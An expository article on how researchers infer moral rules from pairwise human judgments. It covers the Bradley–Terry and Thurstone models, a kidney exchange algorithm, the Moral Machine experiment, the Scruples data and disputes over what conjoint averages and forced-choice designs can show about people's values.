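# Extracting moral generalizations from pairwise human judgments, and what gets lost

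## From two-way moral choices to general rules: the task and its terms

Pairwise moral comparison is a method for studying what people value by showing them two outcomes or two acts and asking which is morally better or worse. One person's answer to one such question is a *pairwise judgment*. Researchers try to use many of these judgments to recover a *moral generalization*, meaning any claim that extends beyond the cases they asked about, whether a ranking of outcomes, a weight on a feature such as age, a principle, or a decision rule for a machine. Psychologists began this work in the 1920s, and statisticians, economists and computer scientists have since added most of the theory.

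### One kidney, two patients

A hospital has one kidney and two 30-year-old patients who need it. Before diagnosis, one had one alcoholic drink a month and the other had five a day. The light drinker also has skin cancer in remission, while the heavy drinker has no other major health problem. Suppose someone is asked who should get the kidney and picks the light drinker.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put this question and 27 others like it to 289 online workers. The fictional patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking and cancer, which makes eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each worker answered all 28 questions, giving 8,092 answers.

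To turn the answers into a rule, the researchers first merged many people's answers into *pooled comparisons*, which don't record who gave which answer. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile a score and assumes that the chance of choosing one profile over another depends only on their two scores. With the best-liked profile set at 1, the light drinker with cancer scored 0.236 and the heavy drinker without it scored 0.103, so the model predicts that about seven in ten people would choose the light drinker. Last, they put the scores into a program that runs a kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The program finds the largest possible number of transplants and, if several solutions reach that number, picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

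In simulations, the old and new programs each matched about 62% of patients, but the new one matched the top-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the bottom-scoring one. It also turned a seven-in-ten preference into one it always follows. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes this effect for another pair of profiles, noting that an algorithm built this way will always save a healthy young light drinker over a healthy young heavy drinker. Participants in the study judged pairs of patients and were never asked about that rule. Freedman and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange.

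### Crimes, roast pork and chatbots

Moral questions were among the technique's first uses. For *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave 266 Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, from vagrancy to homicide, and had them underline the more serious offence in each pair. He reasoned that if 90% of them called A worse than B, but only 55% called B worse than C, then A and B were further apart in seriousness than B and C. He used the proportions for all the pairs to place the offences on a scale, where every sex offence ranked as more serious than every property offence.

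The theory behind the scale is based on a hypothetical judge who answers the same question many times, with impressions that vary each time. Thurstone had 266 judges who answered once each. He treated them as if they were a single judge answering repeatedly, and admitted that this was "a weak point in the argument".

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had meanwhile worked out a similar method for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste tests, where people judge more easily with only a few samples at a time. One of the 1952 examples shows how pooling judgments can hide people's preferences. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with each diet coming up ten times per taster. One taster chose the first diet once and the other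 two diets seven times each. The other taster chose them seven, five and three times. Both tasters cared about the diet, in nearly opposite ways, but the merged counts are 8, 12 and 10, and a statistical test on them finds no sign that diet matters. A test for disagreement between the tasters detects it clearly.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) describes the model's use in chess ratings, university rankings, wine tasting and, lately, language models. The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare, applied pairwise comparison to moral questions again, on a far larger scale. Its makers published their main results in 2018. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 of its comparisons, from 1,303,778 people, to build a system that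 makes these choices itself. Developers of language models rely on the same kind of data, and the statistics are the same, though most of their comparisons are not about morality. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the standard method, in which a scoring model learns from comparisons between two replies to a prompt and the language model then trains against those scores.

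### Values as a comparator

These studies treat human values as what programmers call a *comparator*, a small function that takes two items and returns the one that should come first. A sorting routine needs no other information to put items in order. It can sort a thousand items with about ten thousand calls to its comparator, although there are nearly half a million pairs, because it infers the remaining comparisons. The inference depends on *transitivity*, which means that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is called a *cycle*, and no order is consistent with all three comparisons.

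Treating values as a comparator assumes two things even before transitivity comes up. Flanigan and Si (2026) set out both in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, in the context of learning decision rules.

A two-way moral question assumes, among other things, that the answer depends only on the two outcomes. But someone may think a rule for emergencies should not let harm fall mostly on one group. For them, whom to spare in one emergency depends on whom the rule spares in all the others, which the question leaves out. They can still choose, but only by guessing at or ignoring the part of the problem that matters to them.

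The other assumption is that there is always an answer. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a runaway trolley will hit either a person's mother or a thousand strangers, and there are strong reasons on both sides. In a second example, the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and there are hardly any reasons to prefer either. A *forced choice*, which allows only "the first" or "the second", records both cases as ordinary preferences. Thurstone told students who found two crimes equally serious to underline one anyway, "even if you have to make a sort of guess".

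Flanigan and Si prove that the usual score-based models, including Bradley–Terry, are exactly the special case of their own model in which both difficulties disappear. These models can still be useful, because people often find it much easier to compare two things than to put a number on either, and a researcher may think the easier question justifies the assumptions. Researchers should notice that they are making these assumptions, but it seems they often don't. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, finds that most never define "values" and use "preferences" as a stand-in.

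### Five things a researcher might want

"Learning people's values from comparisons" can mean at least five things, listed here from the least demanding to the most.

1. The majority's answer on a tested pair. This takes a fair sample of people and some counting.
2. A ranking of the tested outcomes. Now the answers have to fit together, and a ranking can overrule the majority on a pair that people judged directly. In Thurstone's data 56% of students called homicide worse than rape, yet his fitted scale puts rape at the top, because of how the two fared against the other 17 offences. He allowed that this might be mere noise. With 266 students, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so it's hard to say.
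3. Weights on features. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which a profile's score comes from separate weights for age, drinking and cancer. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each group of possible victims by 23 numbers and learn a weight on each, for every voter.
4. A principle that covers new cases. Weights can do this mechanically, provided that features really do add up in the same way in cases nobody tested. Freedman and colleagues refused to stretch theirs that far. Nobody in the survey had compared two patients of one kind with three of another, so they used the scores only to break ties between solutions with equally many transplants.
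5. A measure of overall welfare, which can say whether a large gain for a few people outweighs a small loss for many.

The last of these needs a different kind of information. *Ordinal* information ranks two outcomes, while *cardinal* information measures how much better one is than the other. A fitted score misleads people because it is a number with decimals and so looks cardinal. The best-liked kidney profile scores more than four times as high as the runner-up, but Freedman and colleagues warn that saving such a patient need not be four times as important. Noothigattu and colleagues make the same criticism of that study's weights, arguing that if people prefer the young patient 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is nine times as valuable.

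The gap between two pooled scores measures how lopsided the vote was. If everyone thinks A is slightly better than B, the vote is unanimous and the fitted gap is as large as possible. Thurstone's inference that a 90% vote puts two offences further apart than a 55% vote avoids this problem only if the judges' impressions vary about equally for every offence, an assumption he had to add.

How much this matters depends on the rule. Freedman and colleagues reran their simulation with weights that kept the order of the profiles but shrank the gaps to almost nothing (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on). The matches hardly changed, so the order was nearly all that mattered for breaking ties. A program that could give up one transplant to save a better-liked patient would also have needed the sizes of the gaps, which the survey had not measured.

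### Unlimited data

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probabilities that produced them, and the second goes from those probabilities to the behaviour that explains them. More data helps only with the first step. According to *A general theory of identification* (2020), Koopmans also coined the word "identifiability" for what can be inferred "even from an infinite number of observations".

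Something is *identifiable* from moral comparisons if unlimited answers of the given kind would determine it, and *unidentifiable* if two different sets of values would produce the same answers in the same proportions, however many answers were collected. A study can therefore fall short in three ways, only one of which more data would reduce.

The error that shrinks with more data comes from having too few answers. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters with known values and checked how often the learned values picked the same winner as the true ones. They agreed 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors gave about 14 answers each. The simulated voters followed the same model that the researchers then fitted, so a shortage of data was the only possible source of error.

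Real voters may not choose the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and more data does not correct a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues work out which scores the fit converges to when no set of scores can reproduce the true proportions. These are the scores whose predictions come closest to the true proportions on average, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. Two teams could therefore collect unlimited answers from the same population about the same outcomes, but use a different mix of pairs, and get different scores. In this case, the answers still contain the information the model missed, so someone can fit a better model to them later.

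Going back does not help if the question never collected the information. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the respondent's attention times the difference in value between A and B, plus a default, which is a lean toward one option regardless of its value. If 73% of people choose A, the log-odds are about 1. This could mean that A is better by one unit, attention is 1 and there is no lean. It could also mean that B is better by one unit, attention is 1 and people lean toward A by two units, since −1 + 2 is also 1. A million more answers would make the 73% more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations. The paper proves that any values can be made to fit the choices in this way, so without further assumptions the comparisons do not even show which option is better.

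If we rule out defaults, we can again infer the direction of the difference, but not its size as long as attention can vary from pair to pair. Freedman and colleagues' design only partly justifies ruling them out. They reversed the order of the two patients for half of their participants, which corrects for a lean toward the top of the screen but not for a lean toward the answer that sounds respectable. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or ill-informed voters to cancel out when they average over many people. That is right for errors in random directions, but averaging does not remove a lean that most people share.

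Thurstone ran into a problem of this kind at the start. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, also from 1927, he allowed a judge's momentary impressions of two items to be correlated, with a different correlation for each pair. Each pair then supplies one equation but adds its own unknown correlation to the items' unknown positions on the scale, so there are always more unknowns than equations, however many items are added. He avoided this by assuming that the correlation was the same for all pairs. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proved, for a model of the same family, that no number of pairwise choices can reveal such correlations. It proposes asking people to choose the best of three items instead.

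## Choosing the dilemmas and the people: the large crowd datasets

Much of what researchers can infer from people's moral judgments depends on which outcomes they chose to compare and whom they chose to ask. The Moral Machine is a good example because it is huge and its makers published the design in detail.

### Forty million decisions about a failing car

In a Moral Machine dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course or another if it swerves. Visitors to the website see drawings of both outcomes and click on the one they prefer. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by roughly 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

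Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, elderly people, athletes, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The site serves dilemmas in sessions of 13. One is completely random, and the other twelve test six features of the characters, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. In every dilemma, the site also randomises three features of the situation: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are nine features in all and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

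The program controls how the characters differ between the two sides. For a gender dilemma, it draws some women and girls for one side and puts the male counterpart of each on the other, so a female doctor faces a male doctor. In an age dilemma, a boy may face a man or an elderly man, and a man may face an elderly man. In a number dilemma, both sides have the same group, but one side also has extra characters.

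For each feature, Awad and colleagues compared how often people spared the groups on each side of the divide. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The rest, in descending order, were for people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

The age effect is 0.49. An age dilemma always sets a younger group against an older one, so the chances of sparing each group add up to 1, and a difference of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The effect for staying on course, the weakest of the nine, is 0.06, or a split of 53 to 47. In a separate analysis of the random dilemmas, people spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone adult and a lone cat 16 points less often, and they spared a lone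 criminal less often than a lone dog.

The researchers calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then rescaled them to show how far each country lies from the average. A clustering algorithm grouped similar countries into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French ties. People in the Eastern cluster favour the young much less strongly than people elsewhere, and people in the Southern cluster favour them more strongly. The Southern cluster also shows a weaker preference for humans over pets and stronger preferences for women and the fit. These are differences of degree, so respondents in a country far below average on age can still spare the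 young most of the time.

The differences between countries correlate with outside measures. The more a country's answers in the World Values Survey differ from those of the United States, the more its Moral Machine answers do too (a correlation of 0.49). People in more unequal countries favour high-status characters more (0.41). Random clicking would not produce these patterns, so the comparisons between countries seem to reflect real differences, though they are weaker evidence about the size of any one effect.

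### Fixed trolleys and everyday wrongs

The same website had a side mode with almost the opposite design. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, gave everyone the same three dilemmas in random order. In each, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a man in blue intervenes.

- In Switch, he can divert it to a side track, where it kills one person.
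- In Loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the boxcar stops only because it hits the person there.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge into its path.

Averaged over countries, 81% of people chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

The study's order of the three dilemmas comes from comparing three percentages, each from a separate choice between acting and not acting. Participants didn't directly compare pushing a man with flipping a switch. In a country with these averages, anywhere from 30% to 49% of people could accept the sacrifice in Switch and reject it in Footbridge. Every participant answered all three dilemmas and the data are public, so anyone can calculate the actual share.

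Repeating a few dilemmas lets researchers measure each one well. With at least 200 people per country, Awad and colleagues could see that the gap between Switch and Loop is small and similar everywhere, while the gap between Loop and Footbridge is about twice as large and varies a lot between countries. The Moral Machine's main mode spreads its answers very unevenly across dilemmas. Gender dilemmas come in about 14,000 versions, averaging about 430 answers each. Number dilemmas come in about 21 million versions for roughly 6 million answers, so nobody has seen most of them. Any claim about those has to come from averaging over similar dilemmas.

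A third dataset, *Scruples* (2020) by Nicholas Lourie and colleagues, draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to Ai2, the research institute that hosts the data, one part contains 625,000 judgments on 32,000 full stories. The other part, the Dilemmas, pairs short descriptions of actions, and crowdworkers say which action is less ethical. In one pair, one person threatens someone who was harassing them at a poker table, and another orders more food than everyone else when someone else is paying. All five annotators thought ordering the extra food was less ethical.

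*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) used 28,000 of these pairs to train Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts. People had picked the less ethical action in each pair, and Delphi's makers labeled the other action "more morally acceptable." This keeps the ranking intact, but when both actions are bad, "more acceptable" only means less bad, and the pair contains no information about whether either action is acceptable.

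### Features that never vary alone

Researchers estimate a feature's weight from how people's choices change when the feature does. Suppose a person's score for an outcome is *a* times one feature plus *b* times another. If the first feature is always the same on both sides of a dilemma, *a* cancels out and could have any value. If both features always change by the same amount, the choices depend only on *a* + *b*. Weights of 3 and 1 then fit exactly as well as 1 and 3, or 5 and −1, however many people answer.

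All three trolley dilemmas set five lives against one, so they can't show how much the number matters, or whether the 51% in Footbridge would rise with fifty people on the track. In the Moral Machine, every death is certain, the car identifies every character correctly, and the victims are never the respondent's relatives. Awad and colleagues acknowledge these limits. A rule for real cars would need to weigh a 10% risk to one person against a 40% risk to another, which can't be worked out from 39.61 million decisions about certain deaths.

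Footbridge differs from Switch in two ways. In Footbridge, the man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the rescuer has to use physical force on him. Loop helps to separate these differences, because the person's body stops the boxcar but nobody touches them. Crediting the 9-point drop between Switch and Loop to using someone as a means, and the further 21-point drop in Footbridge to personal force, requires two assumptions. The first is that people see the death in Loop as a means, which many find hard to decide. The second is that force matters equally whether or not the death is a means. Testing the second assumption would take a fourth dilemma, in which the rescuer uses force but the death is only a side effect.

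Some Moral Machine features also bundle several attributes together. For the main result on "social status", the researchers compared only homeless people with executives, leaving out dilemmas with doctors, pregnant women or criminals. Homeless people and executives differ in wealth, housing and work, and perhaps in what visitors assume about their character. The result measures the combined effect of these differences, which the researchers labelled "status".

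Missing combinations are a related problem. Passengers can't jaywalk, so they are never shown as crossing legally or illegally. Simply comparing passengers with pedestrians would mix the effect of being in the car with the effect of having no legal status. Awad and colleagues therefore estimated the passenger effect only from dilemmas without crossing signals, and the law effect only from pairs of pedestrian groups. Both estimates are sound, but each covers a narrower set of cases than its label suggests.

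The age effect is less of a problem because researchers can still separate the comparisons it averages over, which are children against adults, adults against the elderly, and children against the elderly. The overall figure of 0.49 doesn't distinguish people who would save a child before an adult but treat adults of all ages alike from people who always prefer the younger person. Researchers can find out which preference is more common by analyzing each type of comparison separately.

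*Scruples* does not come with a list of features. The poker threat and the large order differ in violence, provocation, money and manners, and each sentence appears in few other pairs. Any weights estimated from such data depend on how someone later turns the sentences into features.

### Thirteen answers per person

Fitting a model to each respondent and then combining the models can make chance look like preference, although it sounds more respectful of disagreement than fitting one model to everybody. Someone who plays one session gives only two answers about gender. Among people who decide on grounds unrelated to gender, about a quarter will spare the women both times and another quarter will spare the men both times, so about half will appear to have a consistent gender preference.

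Fitting all the weights at once makes this worse. Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system needs 23 weights per voter, and each answer shows only which of two weighted sums is larger. With only 13 answers, some set of weights will usually reproduce them all, whatever they were. (This holds whenever the 13 differences between the paired groups are linearly independent.) The model then fits random clicks as well as it fits careful answers. Infinitely many other sets of weights fit just as well and give different verdicts on the next dilemma, so the researcher has to choose between them using added assumptions or other people's answers.

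Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, conclude that models based on 13 comparisons have low accuracy, so they fitted one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 samples. This gives each model more data, but it assumes that one set of weights can represent a whole country. Awad and colleagues found no large differences by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion. That finding doesn't support the assumption, because it only shows that the averages of these groups are close. Two people of the same age, income and religion can still disagree about every dilemma.

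The *Scruples* Dilemmas have too few votes per question. The published examples have five votes each, and some split 3–2. If 70% of the relevant population favours one answer, a panel of five will favour the other about 16% of the time. If the population is evenly divided, a 3–2 split is the most likely result, at 62.5%. *Scruples* keeps the vote counts, so a user can tell a 5–0 label from a 3–2 one, but training on the labels alone discards this information.

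### Who chose to answer

Everyone in the Moral Machine data found the website and decided to play. Of the 492,921 who filled in an optional survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The trolley study's survey takers were similar, with 75% men, 75% younger than 32, and 73% college-educated. Both sets of figures cover only the people willing to answer a survey at the end.

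The large sample makes the estimate extremely precise for the people who played, with a standard error of 0.0008 on the age effect, but it doesn't show how much those people differ from everyone else.

Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this sampling bias in the United States. They sorted American survey takers by age, gender, income and education into 300 cells and reweighted them to match census data. The 20 cells with no respondents covered less than 4% of the population. Only the small preference between pedestrians and passengers changed much. This is encouraging, but it depends on what the researchers themselves call a strong assumption, that a 60-year-old woman who plays an online game about fatal crashes judges like other women of her age, income and education who don't.

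Pooling the countries also requires choosing whether to weight them by number of visitors, equally, or by population. Visitor numbers favour places where the site went viral, equal weights give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and population weights let a few very large countries dominate. The published averages use visitor numbers. The researchers say that all three options are both justifiable and open to criticism, which seems right, since how much different people's answers should count is not a statistical question.

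### An average that can point the other way

The nine effects are all estimates of the *average marginal component effect*, or AMCE. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014), introduced it for conjoint experiments, which are surveys where people choose between options that differ in many ways at once, such as two candidates for office. To find the AMCE of gender, start with an option, draw its other features at random, and draw a random opponent. Record 1 if a person chooses the option and 0 if not. Change only the option's gender and record the result again. The AMCE is the average difference, taken over all the other features, all the opponents and all the people:

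AMCE = average of [Y(woman, age; opponent) − Y(man, age; opponent)],

where Y is the 1 or 0. It is natural to assume that a positive AMCE for women means that most people would rather spare a woman than a man, all else equal. A small example shows why this doesn't follow.

In a hypothetical example, five people choose which of two options to spare. Each option has a gender (woman or man) and an age (young or old), drawn evenly and independently. Two of the five look at gender first and spare the woman. If the genders are the same, they spare the younger person. The other three look at age first and spare the younger person. If the ages are the same, they spare the man. When the two options are identical, each of the five tosses a coin.

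A gender-first person always spares a woman when her opponent is a man, which happens half the time. The rest of the time her opponent is another woman, and age or the coin decides, so her chance averages 0.5. Her overall chance of being spared is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. By the same reasoning a man's chance is 0.25, so the effect of being a woman is +0.5.

For an age-first person, gender makes no difference in the half of cases where the ages differ. When the ages are equal, a woman loses to a man and has a 0.5 chance against another woman, so her average chance of winning is 0.25, and a man's is 0.75. The effect of being a woman rather than a man is −0.5 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, which averages to −0.25.

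| | Chance that a woman is spared | Chance that a man is spared | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-first (2 of 5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 |
| Age-first (3 of 5) | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.25 |
| All five | 0.525 | 0.475 | +0.05 |

The AMCE is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05 in favour of women. But if the two options differ only in gender, three of the five people spare the man.

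The sign also depends on which pairs the researcher chooses. If a share *s* of the pairs have equal ages, the AMCE is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 × *s*, or 0.2 − 0.3*s*. It is +0.05 when half of the pairs have equal ages and −0.10 when all of them do. The sign changes when *s* passes two-thirds, even though the five people's preferences stay the same.

### Majority preference or vote share

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an average marginal component effect (AMCE) can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even when every respondent is rational. They therefore object to the common practice among political scientists of treating AMCEs as majority preferences.

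Voting theory explains this. When researchers draw all features evenly and independently, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in *Borda scores*, where an option's Borda score is its average share of wins against all the other options. Rankings give the same result. A gender-first person in the example ranks the options young woman, old woman, young man, old man. Women have an average rank of 1.5 and men 3.5, a gap of two places in women's favor. An age-first person ranks them young man, young woman, old man, old woman, so men average 2 and women 3, a gap of one place in men's favor. Each gender-first person therefore has twice as much effect on the gender result as each age-first person, so two gender-first people outweigh three age-first people.

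People on both sides of the debate call this gap "intensity", but it measures how far a feature moves an option up someone's list, which depends on what else is on the list. The age-first people might feel very strongly that a man should live when the ages are equal, but their gap would still be one place.

The AMCE's inventors and a co-author have replied that it is useful because it combines direction and intensity. Real candidates differ in many ways at once. Even if nearly all voters preferred a right-handed candidate to an otherwise identical left-handed one, that preference would not affect any election, so the AMCE would rightly be close to zero. The AMCE measures a feature's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. If the five people were voters and the options were candidates, women would average 52.5% of the vote and men 47.5%, regardless of what happens when the candidates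 are otherwise equal.

This defence is correct, but those who make it also concede the objection. They warn against concluding from a positive AMCE that most people prefer the feature, and they doubt that a conjoint experiment of the usual size can estimate the share who do, because each respondent gives too few answers. So the two sides disagree mainly about which question matters. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, similarly distinguishes describing what people prefer from estimating how a feature changes an option's chance of selection. Ganter argues that most researchers who use the AMCE want to describe preferences, and that it is unsuitable for this because it mixes preferences with "compositional effects" unrelated to them. Ganter proposes a different measure for describing preferences, the average component preference.

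The defenders' case is strong for elections, where researchers usually study vote shares, but much weaker for moral judgments. The closest equivalent of a vote share in moral judgments is the chance that a randomly chosen visitor spares a randomly assembled group, which depends on which accidents the website shows. Awad and colleagues admit that their crossing signals did not appear with realistic frequency. They reweighted the answers so that each signal setting counts equally, which removes an arbitrary choice but does not make the accidents more realistic.

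### What the headline numbers support

The sizes of the Moral Machine effects depend on its design. Until late in the project, the site always set women against men and young against old, whereas the standard AMCE also includes opponents of the same kind. Suppose half of the age dilemmas had paired groups of the same age. A young group would survive half of those and 74.5% of the rest, or 62.25% overall, and an old group would survive 37.75%. The age effect would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 even though no visitor judged differently. Awad and colleagues say that including such pairs with equal weight would halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status and leave the effect of number unchanged. They say the other three effects would increase, because people would have to decide on something else when the characters were alike.

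This undermines the ranking of the nine features more than anything else in the results. Number and age are next to each other near the top of the published list, but with same-type pairs included, number would have at least twice the effect of age. People appear to care about age almost as much as about the number of lives partly because of how the program generated dilemmas. The order within the five character features is more reliable, since their effects would all shrink by the same factor.

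The direction of the age effect looks reliable for the people who played. A reversal like the one in the five-person example is harder to produce here, because an age dilemma matches the characters on gender and number, so only the three features of the situation can outweigh age. In principle, the result could still hide a majority against the young. Suppose 49% of visitors always spare the young, and the other 51% look only at whether the car has to swerve but would spare the old if swerving made no difference. Because the swerve is random, that 51% would spare the young half the time, and the total would be 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745, which matches the observed figure. But if most of them wanted the car to stay on course, the effect for staying on course would be far larger than 0.06. The remaining possibility is that about half of them favour swerving for its own sake, which is hard to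 believe. The preference for sparing women is weaker, so a much smaller group of this kind could overturn it.

Comparing averages between countries leaves a similar ambiguity. A weaker age effect in the Eastern cluster could mean that fewer people there favour the young. It could also mean that just as many do when all else is equal, but more of them decide by another factor first.

Awad and colleagues describe the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young as possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, but say that policymakers need not follow them. They note that the preference for the young conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 rules, which prohibit any distinction by age. The site had no button for treating everyone equally, so a visitor who agreed with the commission could only ignore age and choose on some other ground. Two age dilemmas per session are too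 few to distinguish that visitor from someone who has no view.

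## Deciding which answers to allow: forced choice, equal treatment and indecision

Suppose a car must hit either a man or a woman, and four people click on the picture in which the woman survives. The first firmly believes that cars should protect women first. The second doesn't care and clicks the nearer picture. The third feels strong reasons on both sides and chooses more or less arbitrarily. The fourth thinks a car should ignore gender, but the page doesn't offer that option. The researcher receives four identical answers. A rule that always saves women would match the first person's view and contradict the fourth's.

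Collecting more responses to the same question won't distinguish the four. Researchers have to change the answer options, and they disagree about which ones to offer.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how many of the Moral Machine's apparent preferences would remain if people could reject them. They recruited about 3,000 people from the United States and Britain, roughly matching national proportions for age, gender and ethnicity, and kept the 2,352 who passed attention checks. Everyone answered eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine feature except species. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

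In the group forced to choose, 87.7% chose to save women. In the group that could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did, so only 2.1% wanted the car to favour either sex. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, at least 85.6% of people like these (87.7 minus 2.1) would save women if forced and choose equal treatment if allowed. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

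The phrase "treat equally" is appealing and leaves out the fact that someone dies, so Bigman and Gray ran a second study with 843 Americans. This time, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

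In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether it would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status, and 89.9% rejected it. This was also a forced choice, but between rules instead of victims, and it bundled the personal features together. Someone who wants cars to favour children but opposes favouring the rich had to accept both or neither, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about using age in particular.

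### The reply, and half a million sliders

The Moral Machine's makers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, answered the criticism in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside it. They point out that the word "kill" appears in the first two options of the original question but not in the third, and suggest it would be just as accurate for the third to say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions between the first study and the reworded one. On gender it fell by only about five points. The wording may not explain all of the change, because the second study also used a different kind of sample, a convenience sample of online workers.

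Awad and colleagues had their own evidence from an unpublished part of the website. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature, and drag each toward the side they wanted to favour or leave it in the middle to favour neither. The published results cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. Their final positions leaned clearly toward humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying on course, the most common position was the middle, which fits the weak effects in the main results. Status was the exception, because visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider.

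These sliders are not quite an independent check. The site set each one to its estimate of the visitor's preference, based on that visitor's earlier answers, so anyone who left a slider alone added to the agreement between the two methods. Awad and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, but a starting point can also influence people who move a slider. The midpoint also had no label, so a visitor who chose it might have wanted cars to ignore the feature or might have had no opinion.

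The reply also argues that anyone who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when clicking, and that if millions had done so, the age effect would have disappeared. This assumes that people who reject a feature as a reason don't use it. The gender result counts against that, since nearly everyone rejected gender as a reason and most of the forced group used it anyway. However, the forced group had only gender to choose by, whereas the options in a Moral Machine dilemma always differ in at least one other way. The argument is therefore stronger for the website than for the questionnaire, but it doesn't rule out that many visitors saved the child and would have preferred a car that couldn't detect age.

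### Impartiality needs a second rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that when a self-driving car must hit someone, people want it to choose *impartially*, in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense. A choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration, here the victims' personal characteristics, doesn't influence it. This rules out some reasons for choosing a victim but doesn't determine who the victim is, so an impartial car that must hit either a man or a woman needs a further decision rule.

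The car could be impartial by always staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between staying and swerving, but these rules don't all give people equal chances. If the woman is in the car's path, a car that always stays on course will certainly kill her, even though her gender played no part. The rules differ more when the groups are unequal in size, because a random choice gives three people the same chance as one. In another of the paper's examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves left, killing only the child, or right, killing only the mother. Choosing at random between the two swerves saves one of them and is just as impartial as staying on course, which kills both.

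Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people three dilemmas (a man or a woman, a doctor or a homeless person, a child or an elderly person) and presented each dilemma three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. People chose the impartial option 76% of the time when that option was for the car to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate. Some of those who chose staying on course may have done so because they object to swerving into somebody, not because they favor impartiality.

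Comparing the wordings side by side shows a large difference between gender and age.

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues, average of the three) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

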